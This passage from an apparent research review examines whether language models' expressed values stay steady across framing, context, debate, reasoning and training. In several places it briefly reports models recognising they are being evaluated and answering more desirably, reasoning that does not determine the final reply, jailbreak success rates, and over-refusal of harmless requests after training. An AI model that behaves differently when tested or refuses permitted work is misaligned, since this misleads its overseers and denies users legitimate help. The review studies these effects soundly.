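The false answers give no reason to be neutral, so the consideration-sampling account doesn't explain this result well. The simulator account does better, because a speaker who has answered "neither" fifty times will probably do so again. But the models could have been repeating the letter (c) rather than its meaning. We can't tell which, because Sandhan and colleagues always used (c) for the neutral answer in this test. If its letter had varied, a model that followed the meaning would have kept choosing "neither", and one that repeated the letter would have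 kept choosing (c).

A model may also infer from earlier questions what kind of conversation it is in. Salecha, Ireland and colleagues varied how many personality questions models saw (*Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*). They found that the models could infer that they were being evaluated, and that this made their answers more socially desirable. A model that looks more agreeable after twenty questions about kindness may have recognised a personality test, and twenty questions about punctuality might have had the same effect. Experiments on question order should therefore keep the number of earlier questions the same and change only their topic.

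### Do unrelated primes work?

Priming experiments are meant to avoid these problems by making an idea salient with material that doesn't ask for an opinion. A model might read about a rescue at sea, for example, and then answer a question about foreign aid. But such material can easily contain an instruction. In an alteration they label "emotional priming", Rupprecht and colleagues tell the model that the answer is very important to their research and that it had better not refuse. This prompt presses the model to answer without favouring any particular answer. It had little or no effect on refusals in the larger models and increased them in Qwen2.5-7B and Yi-1.5-6B. The morality item in *HarvestBench* also carried an implied instruction, since it counted towards the score.

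Kovač and colleagues came closer to pure priming by putting unrelated conversations before their questionnaires. The score for indulgence was higher after jokes, which fits the content of the conversation, as the consideration-sampling account requires. But chess and grammar have no obvious connection to most of the sixteen values that changed. Shifts across so many topics look more like a change of speaker, or a change in how the model uses the scale. Kovač and colleagues also didn't predict the direction of each shift in advance, so one plausible example is weak evidence. Length alone probably didn't cause the shifts, since long stretches of programming work changed GPT-4o's utilities very little.

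The clearest results so far are about surface form. Models' answers changed when researchers moved an option and kept everything else the same. The effects of content are less clear because the content usually came with a new task, a likely speaker or a hint about what the user wanted. Kim and colleagues separated content from such hints in questions with right answers, and found that naming a wrong answer reduced accuracy far more than giving a reason for it.

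A better test would use passages on opposite sides. Suppose the question is whether to release an elderly prisoner early. One passage describes an old man dying alone in hospital, another describes a family grieving for a murdered son, and a third, of the same length, describes repairs to a bridge. None of them mentions prisons. Let p₁, p₂ and p₀ be the probabilities that the model favours release after each passage. Then

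content effect = (p₁ − p₂)/2 and general effect = (p₁ + p₂)/2 − p₀.

Suppose the model favours release 70% of the time after the hospital passage, 65% after the grieving family and 50% after the bridge. The content effect is then 5 points and the general effect is 15. An experimenter who compared only the hospital with the bridge would report a priming effect of 20 points, though any sad story would have produced most of it.

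The experimenter would still have to rule out an implied instruction, since a model might guess that a user who shares a story about a dying man wants to hear "yes". To do this, the experimenter could tell the model that a program picked the passage at random for a proofreading exercise, and have the user argue for early release in some prompts and against it in others. If the content effect is the same whichever view the user states, an attempt to please the user is unlikely to explain it. The experimenter could also shuffle the words of each passage, which keeps the vocabulary but removes the story. If the shuffled version works just as well, the model is responding to words such as "hospital" and "alone", which would hardly count as a reason for releasing anyone.

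## Does a longer context or longer reasoning make answers steadier?

A short passage adds one or two considerations to a prompt, while a whole book or ten rounds of argument adds many more. On the consideration-sampling account, the effect on the answer depends on whether the added considerations are balanced.

In the small model of answering, a respondent's store of considerations has a total weight of 10, and each draw favours "yes" with probability p. If a long text adds a weight of W, and a share r of that weight favours "yes", the probability becomes

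p′ = (10p + Wr) / (10 + W).

The longer the text, the closer p′ gets to r. Suppose a respondent with p = 0.8 reads a text with a weight of 90. Then p′ falls to 0.08 if the whole text argues for "no", and to 0.53 if the text is evenly balanced.

Balanced text makes the answer steadier against a later reminder but less consistent when the question is repeated. A reminder of weight 5 on the "no" side lowers p from 0.80 to 0.53 if the respondent has read nothing, but only from 0.53 to 0.50 after the balanced text. With one draw per answer, two answers to the same question agree 68% of the time without the balanced text and 50% of the time with it.

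Unlike a longer context, written reasoning adds no outside text. It lets the model sample more of the considerations it already has, so repeated answers should agree more often. Zaller and Feldman predicted the same for people who stopped to think, but their prediction failed.

### Before and after a debate or a book

In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models the same questions before and after long discussions or long reading. In some discussions, two models debated opposite sides of a question for ten rounds. In others, one model tried to persuade another with a single technique, such as giving information or citing respected people. The questions covered moral dilemmas and requests that might be unsafe to answer. In one dilemma, street artists want to perform without a permit for amplified sound.

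In the reading task, models summarised texts of up to 80,000 words, then answered 51 questions about policies such as gun control. Seven of the texts leaned conservative and seven leaned progressive. In the research task, the models searched the web for material about the same texts.

The researchers measured stated beliefs by having each model choose between a statement for and a statement against. They measured behaviour in the dilemmas by having the model describe what it would do as the official in charge, and behaviour on policies by having it use simulated tools. For example, the model had to approve or deny a traveller with missing documents at a border checkpoint, and a denial counted as support for stricter immigration controls.

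The table shows the percentage of answers that changed, with stated beliefs first and behaviour second. The persuasion figures are for giving information.

| Model | Debate | Persuasion | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 / 40.6 | 72.7 / 43.3 | 13.5 / 10.1 | 1.7 / 9.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 / 40.0 | 27.2 / 37.8 | 18.4 / 17.8 | 10.6 / 14.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 / 23.9 | 37.8 / 25.0 | 12.2 / 9.1 | 10.1 / 8.1 |
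| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 / 17.8 | 24.4 / 19.4 | 6.7 / 15.6 | 5.3 / 10.8 |
| Grok 4 | – | – | 27.2 / 23.3 | 10.8 / 24.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | – | 13.0 / 25.6 | 9.5 / 23.6 |

A debate puts both sides into the context, so on the consideration-sampling account it should move a model less than one-sided persuasion does. GPT-5 fits this prediction, since all five persuasion techniques changed more of its stated beliefs (61% to 73%) than debate did. For DeepSeek, debate changed slightly more (44%) than persuasion did (38% to 42%), and the other two models showed no clear difference. But a debate may not be balanced for the model, because it could probably already draw on its own arguments, so most of the new considerations came from its opponent.

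GPT-5's figures also depend on its opponent, because Geng and colleagues paired models from different families. They note that Claude often refused the unsafe requests, which made it more likely to convince the other model that a request was harmful. Some of GPT-5's changes may therefore reflect greater caution about risky requests rather than a change in moral views.

The debates don't fit easily with a strong version of the simulator account. After a model has defended a position for ten rounds, its context is full of evidence that the speaker holds that position, yet GPT-5 gave up more than half of its positions. To explain this, a proponent of the account would have to argue that the character was an agreeable assistant all along.

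### How many answers would have changed anyway?

Geng and colleagues do not report how often the models changed their answers when simply asked again. The models gave reasons before choosing, and those reasons can vary by chance. If a model independently picks one side with probability q each time, two of its answers differ with probability 2q(1 − q). At q = 0.85, that is about 26%. The debates used questions on which the two models had disagreed. Many of these are probably close calls, where q is near 0.5 and almost half of the answers would change by chance.

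The significance tests for the reading task don't settle this, because they compare the share of changed answers with zero. A share can't be negative, so random changes could also produce a significant result.

Gemini changed between 23% and 33% of its tool choices after each of the fourteen texts, whatever the text's politics, which looks like ordinary variation. Grok changed 59% to 70% of its tool choices after four of the conservative texts but only 10% to 23% after the progressive ones, a difference too large to be due to chance.

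The stated beliefs also moved towards the politics of the text, and moved further after conservative texts. Claude changed 27% of its answers on average after a conservative text and 9% after a progressive one. Geng and colleagues point out that the models' answers were already mostly progressive, which left more room to move to the right. The small model gives the same result, because a reminder has little effect on an answer that already agrees with it.

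In AIhub's *The malleable mind* (2026), Jiayi Geng writes that more capable models often shift further. The evidence for this is weak, because DeepSeek changed nearly as many stated beliefs as Gemini after reading, and more than Claude after debates. The article also says Grok was "trained" on conservative texts, but Grok only read them in its context window, so a new conversation would start without the shift. All six models date from 2025, and newer ones may respond differently.

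### Does more text mean a bigger shift?

Geng and colleagues also varied the length of the persuasion from two to ten rounds for GPT-5 and Claude. The models' stated beliefs changed mostly in the early rounds, while their behaviour kept changing as the conversation went on.

We would expect the first pattern if each round adds the same weight to a small store. Suppose the store has a weight of 10, p starts at 0.2, and every round adds a weight of 5 for "yes". After two rounds p is 0.60, and after ten it is 0.87, so the first two rounds raise p more than the next eight. If the store has a weight of 100 instead, p is 0.27 after two rounds and 0.47 after ten, so most of the change comes later. The account can reproduce both patterns if actions draw on a larger store than statements do, perhaps because an action also brings in the rules of the job. But nobody has measured the two stores, and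 we proposed this explanation after seeing the results.

To test the effect of reading length, the researchers compared excerpts of 5,000, 20,000 and 80,000 tokens from two conservative and two progressive works. Longer excerpts from the conservative works generally produced larger shifts. The progressive works produced a shift early or not at all. The researchers picked works that had already produced visible changes, so the four are not a random selection.

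### Which sentences in a book shift the answers?

A book could change a model's answer about gun control through what it says about guns or through the rest of its content. To find out which, Geng and colleagues used a program that scores how similar two pieces of text are in meaning, and picked out the 10, 50, 100 or 200 sentences in a text that were most similar to each policy topic. They then showed the model either only those sentences or the text without them. They tested Grok 4 and DeepSeek V3.1 with six texts and ten topics.

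The full conservative texts changed 90.0% of Grok's answers, and the full progressive texts changed 70.0%. The table shows the percentages when the sentences were hidden or shown alone.

| Sentences selected | Conservative, hidden | Conservative, shown alone | Progressive, hidden | Progressive, shown alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 86.7 | 76.7 | 73.3 | 63.3 |
| 50 | 83.3 | 90.0 | 76.7 | 70.0 |
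| 100 | 90.0 | 86.7 | 83.3 | 73.3 |
| 200 | 90.0 | 90.0 | 53.4 | 73.3 |

Geng and colleagues conclude that the shifts come mainly from the broader framing of the whole text. Hiding the relevant sentences had no consistent effect, which supports this conclusion. They also write that showing only those sentences "fails to induce the same degree of belief change", but Grok's results contradict this. Fifty such sentences shifted Grok's answers as much as the whole book did, and ten produced most of the shift.

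DeepSeek's results are weak evidence either way. The full texts changed only 16.7% and 10.0% of its answers, and each percentage seems to be based on about 30 combinations of text and topic, so a single answer changes it by about 3 points. Grok's results are limited because these ten topics and six texts were unusually favourable to a shift, judging by the 27% of answers it changed in the main reading experiment.

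Hiding sentences is also a weak test. If sentences average 20 words, an 80,000-word text has 4,000 of them, so hiding 200 removes only 5%. The similarity score is crude too. A sentence about the dangers of a powerful state is a reason to oppose gun control, but it may score low because it never mentions guns. The simplest reading of Grok's results is that fifty relevant sentences are enough to shift an answer but aren't necessary, because the rest of the book can also shift it.

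The simulator account can easily explain this, because almost any fifty sentences from a conservative book would suggest a conservative author, and the model then answers as that author would. On the consideration-sampling account, the book makes general considerations salient, such as respect for tradition or distrust of government, and these bear on many policies. Grok may also have taken the questions to be about the book it had just summarised.

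The differences between books don't show clearly why the books change answers. In each of the four closed models, Russell Kirk's *The Conservative Mind*, a modern history of conservative thought that begins with Edmund Burke, changed more than twice as many answers as Burke's *Reflections on the Revolution in France*. Kirk's book may suggest a speaker with opinions about present-day policy, or it may state the general principles more directly. GPT-5 changed most after *Mandate for Leadership*, a recent policy handbook, with 31% of its answers changing compared with 2% after Burke. This suggests that specific content matters too, but Claude changed more after Kirk than after the handbook.

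A better test would use a progressive critic's fair summary of a conservative book, which contains the conservative considerations but has a progressive author. A shift to the right in the model's answers would favour the consideration-sampling account, and a shift to the left would favour the simulator account. Using fifty random sentences from the same book would test whether relevance to the topic matters.

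### Drift over long conversations

A conversation differs from a book because the model writes part of the context. *Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) describes how this could lead to drift. The model infers something from the user's message, and its reply contains that inference. The reply stays in the context and affects how the model interprets the next message. This is a theoretical framework, not an experiment, but the small model shows what such a loop could do.

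Suppose a model's store has a total weight of 10, split evenly between "yes" and "no", and each answer adds 5 to the side it took. After one "yes", the probability of another is 67%, and after two it is 75%. Each further answer is a smaller part of the total, so the share of "yes" answers in the conversation eventually settles. But it is equally likely to settle anywhere from 0% to 100%. Each conversation would look consistent by the end, but two conversations could still end up on opposite sides.

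A user can shift a model's answers over a long series of conversations. *BeliefShift* (Myakala, Agrawal and Manche, 2026) tested how well seven older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, tracked users' changing views on health, politics, personal values and products. The test used 2,400 simulated series of conversations, each with 10 to 50 sessions. Models that adapted strongly to the user were poor at resisting drift, while models that stuck to facts missed real changes in users' views.

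The test is about users' beliefs, so it doesn't show how far the models' own expressed values moved. But it suggests how a context could become one-sided without anyone trying to persuade the model. If the user mentions one side's considerations and the model repeats them approvingly, they appear in the context twice. Myakala and colleagues also cite work by Dongre and colleagues on when drift levels off, as it does in the small model.

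Lu and colleagues found that models respond mostly to the latest user message, which suggests that the build-up may be weak. However, they measured the model's character, not its answers to value questions.

### Short answers and long ones

A model can also produce more considerations itself. In *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, Nair and Wang (2025) compared the values that models expressed in short and long answers. They tested small open models from five families, each before and after post-training. Their main dataset was 1,360 everyday dilemmas, such as whether to confront a friend who keeps eating your food.

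For the short answers, the model only picked one of two actions, each with a list of values such as honesty or privacy. Nair and Wang scored these choices with an algorithm designed to rate players in team games. The chosen action's values count as the winning team, so their ratings go up, and the ratings of the other action's values go down.

For the long answers, the model wrote 5, 10 or 20 arguments, starting with the action it agreed with and the values it found most fitting. GPT-4o then labelled the values in each argument. If a value first appears in argument i out of k, its position is i/k, and the model's preference for it is

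w = −(average of i/k over the responses that mention it).

A value that first appears in the second of ten arguments in one response and the fourth of ten in another therefore scores −0.3.

Scores from the short and long answers were only weakly correlated. Post-training improved the match a little. Among the long answers, scores from 10 and 20 arguments agreed better with each other than either did with scores from five, especially on the everyday dilemmas. The long answers generally agreed less on 63 survey questions about topics such as crime and automation.

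If each list is a sample of considerations, larger samples should resemble each other more, as the lists of 10 and 20 arguments do. But a list of five also gives coarser positions and leaves out more values, so it would be a noisier measure even if the model's preferences were fixed. The weak match between short and long answers could also come from a difference in labeling, because the values came from the dataset's labels for one set and from GPT-4o's for the other.

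Nair and Wang also had models write the same list ten times at a temperature of 0.9. The order of the values was more consistent across attempts after post-training. This fits the idea that post-training concentrates a model's answers, but it doesn't show that writing more arguments steadies them.

Long answers are biased samples too. In its short answers, Qwen2-7B ranked respect and trust above avoiding conflict. When it wrote an argument for letting the friend's behaviour go, it mentioned considerations on both sides but argued against the side it had ranked lower, adding that doing so could damage respect and trust. Asking a model for more arguments may therefore produce a longer case for the same conclusion.

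### Does reasoning help a model act on its stated values?

In *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026) tested whether reasoning brings a model's advice closer to the values it endorses. They collected 4,941 requests for advice, worded so that none named a value. For each request, a model first labeled each of ten values, such as security, achievement and tradition, as one the advice should encourage, discourage or stay neutral on. It then replied to the user, either directly or after four steps of written reasoning.

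Two other models labelled the values in each reply. Rakshit and colleagues scored how well these labels matched the stated values, with 1 as a perfect match. The table shows the results on 500 of the requests.

| Model | Direct reply | Reply after reasoning | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.453 | 0.415 | 0.303 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.477 | 0.498 | 0.307 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.477 | 0.432 | 0.284 |
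| Qwen3-8B | 0.442 | 0.399 | 0.302 |

Reasoning made the match slightly worse in three models and slightly better in Gemini 3 Flash, and all four differences were statistically significant. GPT-4o showed the same decline on the full set of requests.

The researchers compared GPT-4o's reasoning with its replies to see which values were lost between them. Stimulation, power and achievement often appeared in the reasoning but not in the advice, while the advice more often retained security and concern for others in general. Rakshit and colleagues suggest that post-training may favour socially acceptable replies. They call the pattern "pseudo-deliberation" because the reasoning looks principled but doesn't determine the reply.

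In another test, a set of cooperating models revised GPT-4o's reasoning to fit its stated values better, and GPT-4o then wrote a new reply. The match between the replies and those values was 0.43 to 0.44, compared with 0.43 without the revision. Revising the direct reply instead raised the match from 0.45 to between 0.54 and 0.58. The same labelling system guided the revisions and scored them, which favours the revised replies. But human judges also preferred the revised replies in about two-thirds of the comparisons that weren't ties. They preferred replies based on revised reasoning somewhat less often, in 57% to 60%.

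This is a problem for the idea that every consideration a model writes down counts towards its answer. But a consideration can affect advice without appearing in it. A model might write in its reasoning that a new job would be exciting but too risky, then recommend staying without mentioning excitement. The score treats any value the reply omits as neutral, so this reply would count as a mismatch if the model had said that the advice should encourage excitement.

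A lower match between advice and stated values also doesn't show that the advice is less steady. The models ran at temperature zero, so the experiment doesn't measure how much their advice varies when the same question is repeated. The stated values were answers to a single prompt, and reasoning may have brought up something relevant that those answers missed. Both GPT-5.4 models did better with reasoning on Ajayi and colleagues' test of coherence, which compares choices with one another instead of with stated values.

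### Does reasoning gather considerations or follow the first one?

More reasoning steadies an answer in the small model only because the draws are independent. They may not be independent in a language model, because each sentence it writes depends on the ones before. A first reason for "yes" may lead to more reasons for "yes", much as the teacher in Zaller and Feldman's study saw only one side of the issue in each interview.

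The loop described for long conversations can also represent this. Suppose a store of considerations has a weight of 6 for "yes" and 4 for "no". The model draws nine considerations from it, writes them down, and gives the answer that most of them favour. In one version the draws are independent, and in the other each consideration the model writes adds a weight of 5 to its own side.

| | One consideration | Nine, independent | Nine, self-reinforcing |
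|---|---|---|---|
| Two askings agree | 52% | 61% | 53% |
| All nine are on the same side | – | 1% | 23% |
| "Yes" if the first favours "yes" | 100% | 83% | 85% |
| "Yes" if the first favours "no" | 0% | 59% | 30% |

If each consideration drawn makes the next more likely to favor the same side, an answer based on nine considerations is hardly any steadier than an answer based on one. The reasoning would often look more decisive, because all nine considerations would favor the same side in almost a quarter of cases, but asking again could easily produce an equally decisive case for the other side.

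In Trhlik and colleagues' writing tasks, models settled on an answer about halfway through their reasoning or later. This is some evidence against the most extreme view, that the first consideration determines the answer. The opening sentences could still have a weaker influence.

An experimenter could measure this pull by writing the first sentence of the reasoning and letting the model continue. That sentence would give a reason for "yes" in half of the runs and a reason for "no" in the other half. In the example, the share of "yes" answers differs between the two openings by 23 points if the draws are independent and by 55 points if they are self-reinforcing. To see whether reasoning makes the answers agree more often, the experimenter would also need to ask each question many times with and without reasoning, at a temperature above zero and with no supplied opening.

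## Which interventions make a model's expressed values steadier?

Suppose a model says "yes" 90% of the time under one frame and 30% under another. Averaging the two gives 60%, and repeating the whole test will give about 60% again. The measurement is steady, but it matches neither frame, and the model is as easy to sway as before. An intervention on the model might instead bring the two rates to 65% and 55%. The average would still be 60%, but a user could then expect roughly that rate under either frame.

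Averaging answers across frames is enough for some purposes, such as comparing models. On the trait account, the average also approaches the model's real value, but on the consideration-sampling account it depends on which frames the researcher chose. One frame like the 90% one and one like the 30% one average to 60%. Three like the first and one like the second would average to 75%, and on that account there is no reason to prefer 60%.

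### Averaging over orders and wordings

Repeating the same prompt is the easiest way to average and usually does the least good. If a researcher picks F framings at random and asks each one R times, the variance of the average is

σ_f²/F + σ_r²/(F × R),

where σ_f² is the variance between framings and σ_r² is the variance between repeated answers to one framing. More repeats shrink only the second term, so a thousand answers under the 90% frame just give a very precise 90%. Setting the temperature to zero nearly removes the second term and leaves the first. This is why *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) warns against reading near-perfect consistency at temperature zero as a stable disposition. Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026), in *GYROval*, cite an estimate by Žatuchin in which going from one repeat to twenty raised a reliability score only from 0.347 to 0.365.

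Counterbalancing divides the same number of samples among different conditions. For example, *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) reversed the answer scale for half of its samples, because the order of the options shifted a small model's average answer by about a fifth of the scale. But other features of the prompt often matter more than order. In tests of Google's Gemma 4, *Words Speak Louder Than Order* (2026) found that framing had about four times as much effect as presentation order, so balancing the order would leave the larger effect in place.

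Counterbalancing can also hide the bias it is supposed to remove. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (Won, Jang and Kim, 2026) gave nine models 18 value dilemmas, asking each dilemma 20 times with the options labelled one way and 20 times with the labels swapped. On one dilemma, Claude Opus 4.8 answered "B" all 40 times, whichever option "B" stood for. Averaging over both labellings gives 50% for each option, the same result as for a model that chooses each option half the time under each labelling.

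Researchers use averages such as Won and colleagues' index to judge how committed a model is. The index is the average of 2|P − 0.5| over all dilemmas, where P is the share of answers that favour one option, so 0 looks neutral and 1 looks fully committed. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 0.06, but it had favoured the same letter under both labellings in all 18 dilemmas. When the researchers used a different connection to the model and let it reason, it scored 0.63 and favoured the same letter under both labellings in only 22% of dilemmas. Won and colleagues recommend reporting this percentage alongside any average. An indifferent model would reach about 34% by chance, so only a clearly higher figure shows a fixation on letters.

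Using many wordings extends the same remedy. Didenko and colleagues cite work by Mizrahi and colleagues, who found that the ranking of models on 25 benchmark tasks often depended on the prompt template. On ten of the tasks, agreement between templates was poor. A single wording can therefore make one model look better than another by accident. However, many paraphrases of a bare question still measure only how the model answers bare questions. The writing tasks changed models' choices far more than paraphrasing did, so a researcher who wants to know how a model behaves when it carries out tasks should vary the tasks too.

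### How GYROval ranks models

GYROval is an attempt to measure values robustly by testing whether the ranking of models stays stable when their scores shift. Each of its 224 short scenarios has two acceptable courses of action. Half of them set obedience against personal freedom, and half set sacred against secular values. In some scenarios the model advises someone, and in others it acts as an agent, chooses on a person's behalf or judges someone's behaviour. Didenko and colleagues gave the scenarios to twenty models at temperature zero, at least 30 times each. They also tested eleven of the models in a Russian translation and at a second temperature.

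Models chose the freer or more secular option 80% of the time when judging someone's behaviour, but 57% of the time when acting as an agent. They chose it 76% of the time in scenarios about family and 55% in scenarios about science. Some of these differences may come from the scenarios, since each role and theme has its own set. The models' rankings agreed across roles, themes, languages and temperatures more than expected by chance, though mostly at the top and bottom. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked first or second in every role, while the Russian model T-lite ranked 19th in one role and 4th in another.

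Some of this stability may come from the order of the options, which GYROval never changes. Didenko and colleagues could automatically identify the freer or more secular option in 141 scenarios, and it came second in 129 of them. A model that tends to pick the second option would rank high in every role and every language. Meyer and colleagues found a similar problem in personality questionnaires, where a steady habit looked like a trait. A pilot study found no substantial order effects, but its records omit which models it tested and how large the effects were. The models gave almost identical answers every time at temperature zero, so most of the 30 repeats would have been more useful with the options reversed. Didenko and colleagues plan to do this for some of the models.

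A reliable ranking could help a company choose between two models, but the company would still need the score for the role it has in mind.

### Fixed primes and stated values

A fixed prime is text that appears in every prompt, so that the same considerations are always salient. In the small model of answering, suppose a respondent draws one consideration from a store with a total weight of 10, split evenly between "yes" and "no". A reminder of weight 5 for "no" lowers the chance of "yes" from 50% to 33%. If every prompt also contains a prime of weight 30 for "yes", the same reminder lowers the chance from 88% to 78%. The prime makes the answer steadier by pushing it far toward "yes".

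Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*, tried an early version of this called value anchoring. They gave six models a 57-item questionnaire about 19 values. In the basic version, the model rated how similar it was to each person described. The anchored version also told the model to answer as a person who holds a particular value, such as protecting the natural environment.

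People who value independence often value novelty too, and care less about conformity. Rozen and colleagues mapped such relationships between values for each model and measured how far each map was from the human one, with 0 as a perfect match. Anchoring reduced the distance from 0.92 to 0.23 for GPT-4 and from 0.87 to 0.11 for Gemini Pro, both at temperature zero. For GPT-4, a short description of an invented person worked almost as well (0.25).

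The models rated the anchored value highest, gave related values similar ratings and rated opposing values lower. The simulator account predicts this most directly, because one stated value is evidence about what kind of person is speaking. But Rozen and colleagues measured how well the answers in one session fit together, and didn't test whether an anchored model keeps its answers when someone reframes the questions. An anchor also replaces whatever values the model would otherwise have expressed.

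In a follow-up, *Teaching Values to Machines*, Yehudai, Rozen and Gera (2026) asked seven models more than five million questions, including some about behaviour such as giving to charity. When the prompt stated a value, the links between the models' values and behaviour resembled the human pattern, with an average correlation of 0.59. When the prompt instead contained a value questionnaire filled in by a model that had been given a stated value, the correlation was 0.42. The questionnaire's forty answers should reveal more about a speaker than a two-sentence value statement, so this result counts somewhat against the simulator account, though some of the models may just be bad at reading questionnaires.

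Results on persistence are mixed. *You don't need a personality test to know these models are unreliable* (2023) found that adding a persona to the prompt had limited benefits for consistency at best. In *Stable Personas* (2026), models with a strong persona described themselves in almost the same way at turn 18 of a conversation as at turn 6. But observers rated the persona as less noticeable by the end, a decline that a questionnaire alone would not have detected.

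Developers usually state values in a system prompt, their standing instructions for every conversation. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) used system prompts to give three small models personas, such as a sarcastic, loving or poetic one. They added a line to the user's message asking the model to drop any role-play and answer naturally, and the models often went back to sounding like a generic assistant. The consideration-sampling account predicts that later text can outweigh a system prompt, and the simulator account predicts that this line will bring back the usual assistant. The test is a rather poor measure of system prompts, since a user who asks a model to stop acting may reasonably expect it to stop. It also doesn't measure whether a model instructed to value all lives equally would do so in both a news article and a school essay.

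### Can a steadier answer be a worse one?

In *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026), models played patients and filled in a clinical questionnaire. In 30% of the combinations of question and condition, all 50 runs gave the same score. But the scores were higher than those published for the real cases, and in four of five models they rose further during a neutral conversation.

Huang and Lee (2026), in *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, found a similar problem. Three models used six facts about each of 340 Americans, such as age and party, to predict how that person had answered two survey questions about vaccines. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made nearly the same prediction for each person in all ten runs. But it predicted that 34% of them would disagree that vaccines are safe, when only 4% did.

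Huang and Lee also tested whether better prompts would help. On a question about federal oversight of vaccine safety, a formal prompt that listed each person's details raised Sonnet's agreement with individuals by 0.046, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the overall spread of predicted answers moved further from the real one, by an average of 0.036 points on the three-point answer scale.

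A prompt can make a model more accurate about individuals but less accurate about the total. Suppose five people out of ten said "yes". With one prompt, the model predicts "yes" for five people, three of whom said it. It is correct for six people, and its total is right. With another prompt, it predicts "yes" for eight people, including all five who said it. It is correct for seven people, but its total is three too high.

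Most of the prompt changes did not cause this harm. Of the 17 changes in the spread of answers that were clearly different from zero, 15 were improvements. Sonnet's agreement also rose without its errors shrinking, because the agreement measure can rise when predictions become more spread out. Huang and Lee conclude that, for each model, researchers need to check individual predictions separately from the overall distribution.

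### Showing both sides or starting afresh

A prompt can list considerations on both sides of a question to reduce a frame's effect on which ones the model uses. Suppose a respondent draws one consideration from a store with a total weight of 10, 80% of it for "yes". A frame that adds a weight of 5 makes the chance of "yes" 87% if it favors "yes" and 53% if it favors "no". If the prompt also includes a balanced list with a total weight of 30, those chances become 62% and 51%. The gap shrinks from 33 points to 11, but the average also falls from 70% to 57%. On the trait account, the list should have very little effect, and on the simulator account, it suggests an even-handed author.

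*DeFrame* (Lim, Kim and Whang, 2026) tested something similar on stereotypes. A claim such as "men are more rational than women" can also be put as "women are more emotional than men", and models may respond differently to the two. After giving a first answer, a model considered the opposite framing, wrote guidelines for a fair answer and revised its answer. In the main test, the model had to decide which of two people fitted a description, but the text didn't contain enough information to tell, so the right answer was always "unknown".

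Averaging the bias scores from positive and negative framings would have hidden some large gaps between them. On a scale where 0 is unbiased, Qwen2.5-7B scored −6 on positively framed questions about disability and 27 on negatively framed ones. Older prompts meant to reduce bias improved such averages but often left the gap between framings. Across eight models, the new method reduced the gap by 92% and the overall bias by 93%.

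These two figures are so close that the models may have learned from the prompt to answer "unknown" nearly every time, which would close the gap without any weighing of reasons. Most value questions have no such safe answer. Lim and colleagues' results are encouraging for prompts that show both sides, but a test on real dilemmas could turn out differently.

Clearing the context removes considerations instead of adding them. On all three accounts, starting a fresh conversation brings back the original answer. Partial clearing is less predictable. In the earlier example, ten rounds of persuasion raised a model's chance of saying "yes" from 20% to 87%. If the software keeps only the last two rounds, the chance is still 60%. A summary of the conversation might shrink each argument equally, or it might keep one side's conclusion and drop the other side's reasons.

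There seems to be no experiment that compares clearing, shortening and summarising the same conversation. The closest evidence is that Sandhan and colleagues got different personality profiles depending on whether they asked questions separately or kept the conversation history. Whichever account is correct, a reset also discards information the model should still use, such as an allergy the user mentioned an hour ago.

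### Training for consistency or character

Consistency training changes the model's weights. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, take a prompt and add text that should make no difference, such as the user's guess at the answer. One method trains the model to answer the altered prompt as it answered the original. Another trains its internal activations on the altered prompt to match those on the original.

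Both methods made models less likely to agree with a user's wrong guess, without lowering their scores on a test of general knowledge. They can also protect against jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into answering harmful requests. Training on answers cut the success rate of one set of jailbreaks against Gemini 2.5 Flash from 68% to 3%, but the model also refused more harmless requests that looked harmful. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) applies the idea to other parts of a model's computation and to attacks that try to change its persona.

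For value questions, it is hard to choose the clean prompt. Trhlik and colleagues found that models gave unusual answers to bare questions, so using the bare question, the obvious choice, could train a model to make every other answer match an outlier. Training also copies any flaws in the clean answer, and Irpan and colleagues warn that it could make a model consistently unsafe.

*Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) compared four versions of consistency training on two small models, using hints such as "I believe the answer is B". All four versions made wrong hints less influential, but correct hints lost about as much influence. The effect also weakened when the hint came after the answer options instead of before the question, where it had been in training. When the hint was at the end of the prompt, two of the versions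 reduced the model's tendency to follow wrong hints by less than a tenth.

It's unclear whether a model should do better with correct hints. A bare hint contains no argument, and a model that can't work out the answer can't check the hint either. But users are often right, and a model that has learned to discount what they say may discount their good reasons too. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2025), cited by Gupta and colleagues, found that training a model only to resist persuasion made it worse at accepting useful persuasion.

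They also looked inside the models and found that, before training, a few components carried much of a hint's influence to the answer. After training, resetting those components still corrected 60% to 91% of the errors that hints caused. Training had apparently reduced the hint's influence without changing which components carried it. This fits the idea that a prompt sets how much weight each consideration gets, though a hint isn't really a consideration.

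Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, come closest to training values directly. They rewarded Qwen3-14B for treating matched political topics alike, for example when criticising socialism and capitalism. Its score for even-handed language rose from 21% to 62%, and its score for helpfulness on such requests rose from 52% to 95%. The training also affected forced choices about human lives. The model had valued white people's lives above those of every other group, and after training it valued all four groups more equally. This made the model's values more equal, which is different from making them steadier across frames. The training had to reward both balance and helpfulness, because rewarding balance alone led to hedging and rewarding helpfulness alone led the model to argue for whatever position it was prompted to take.

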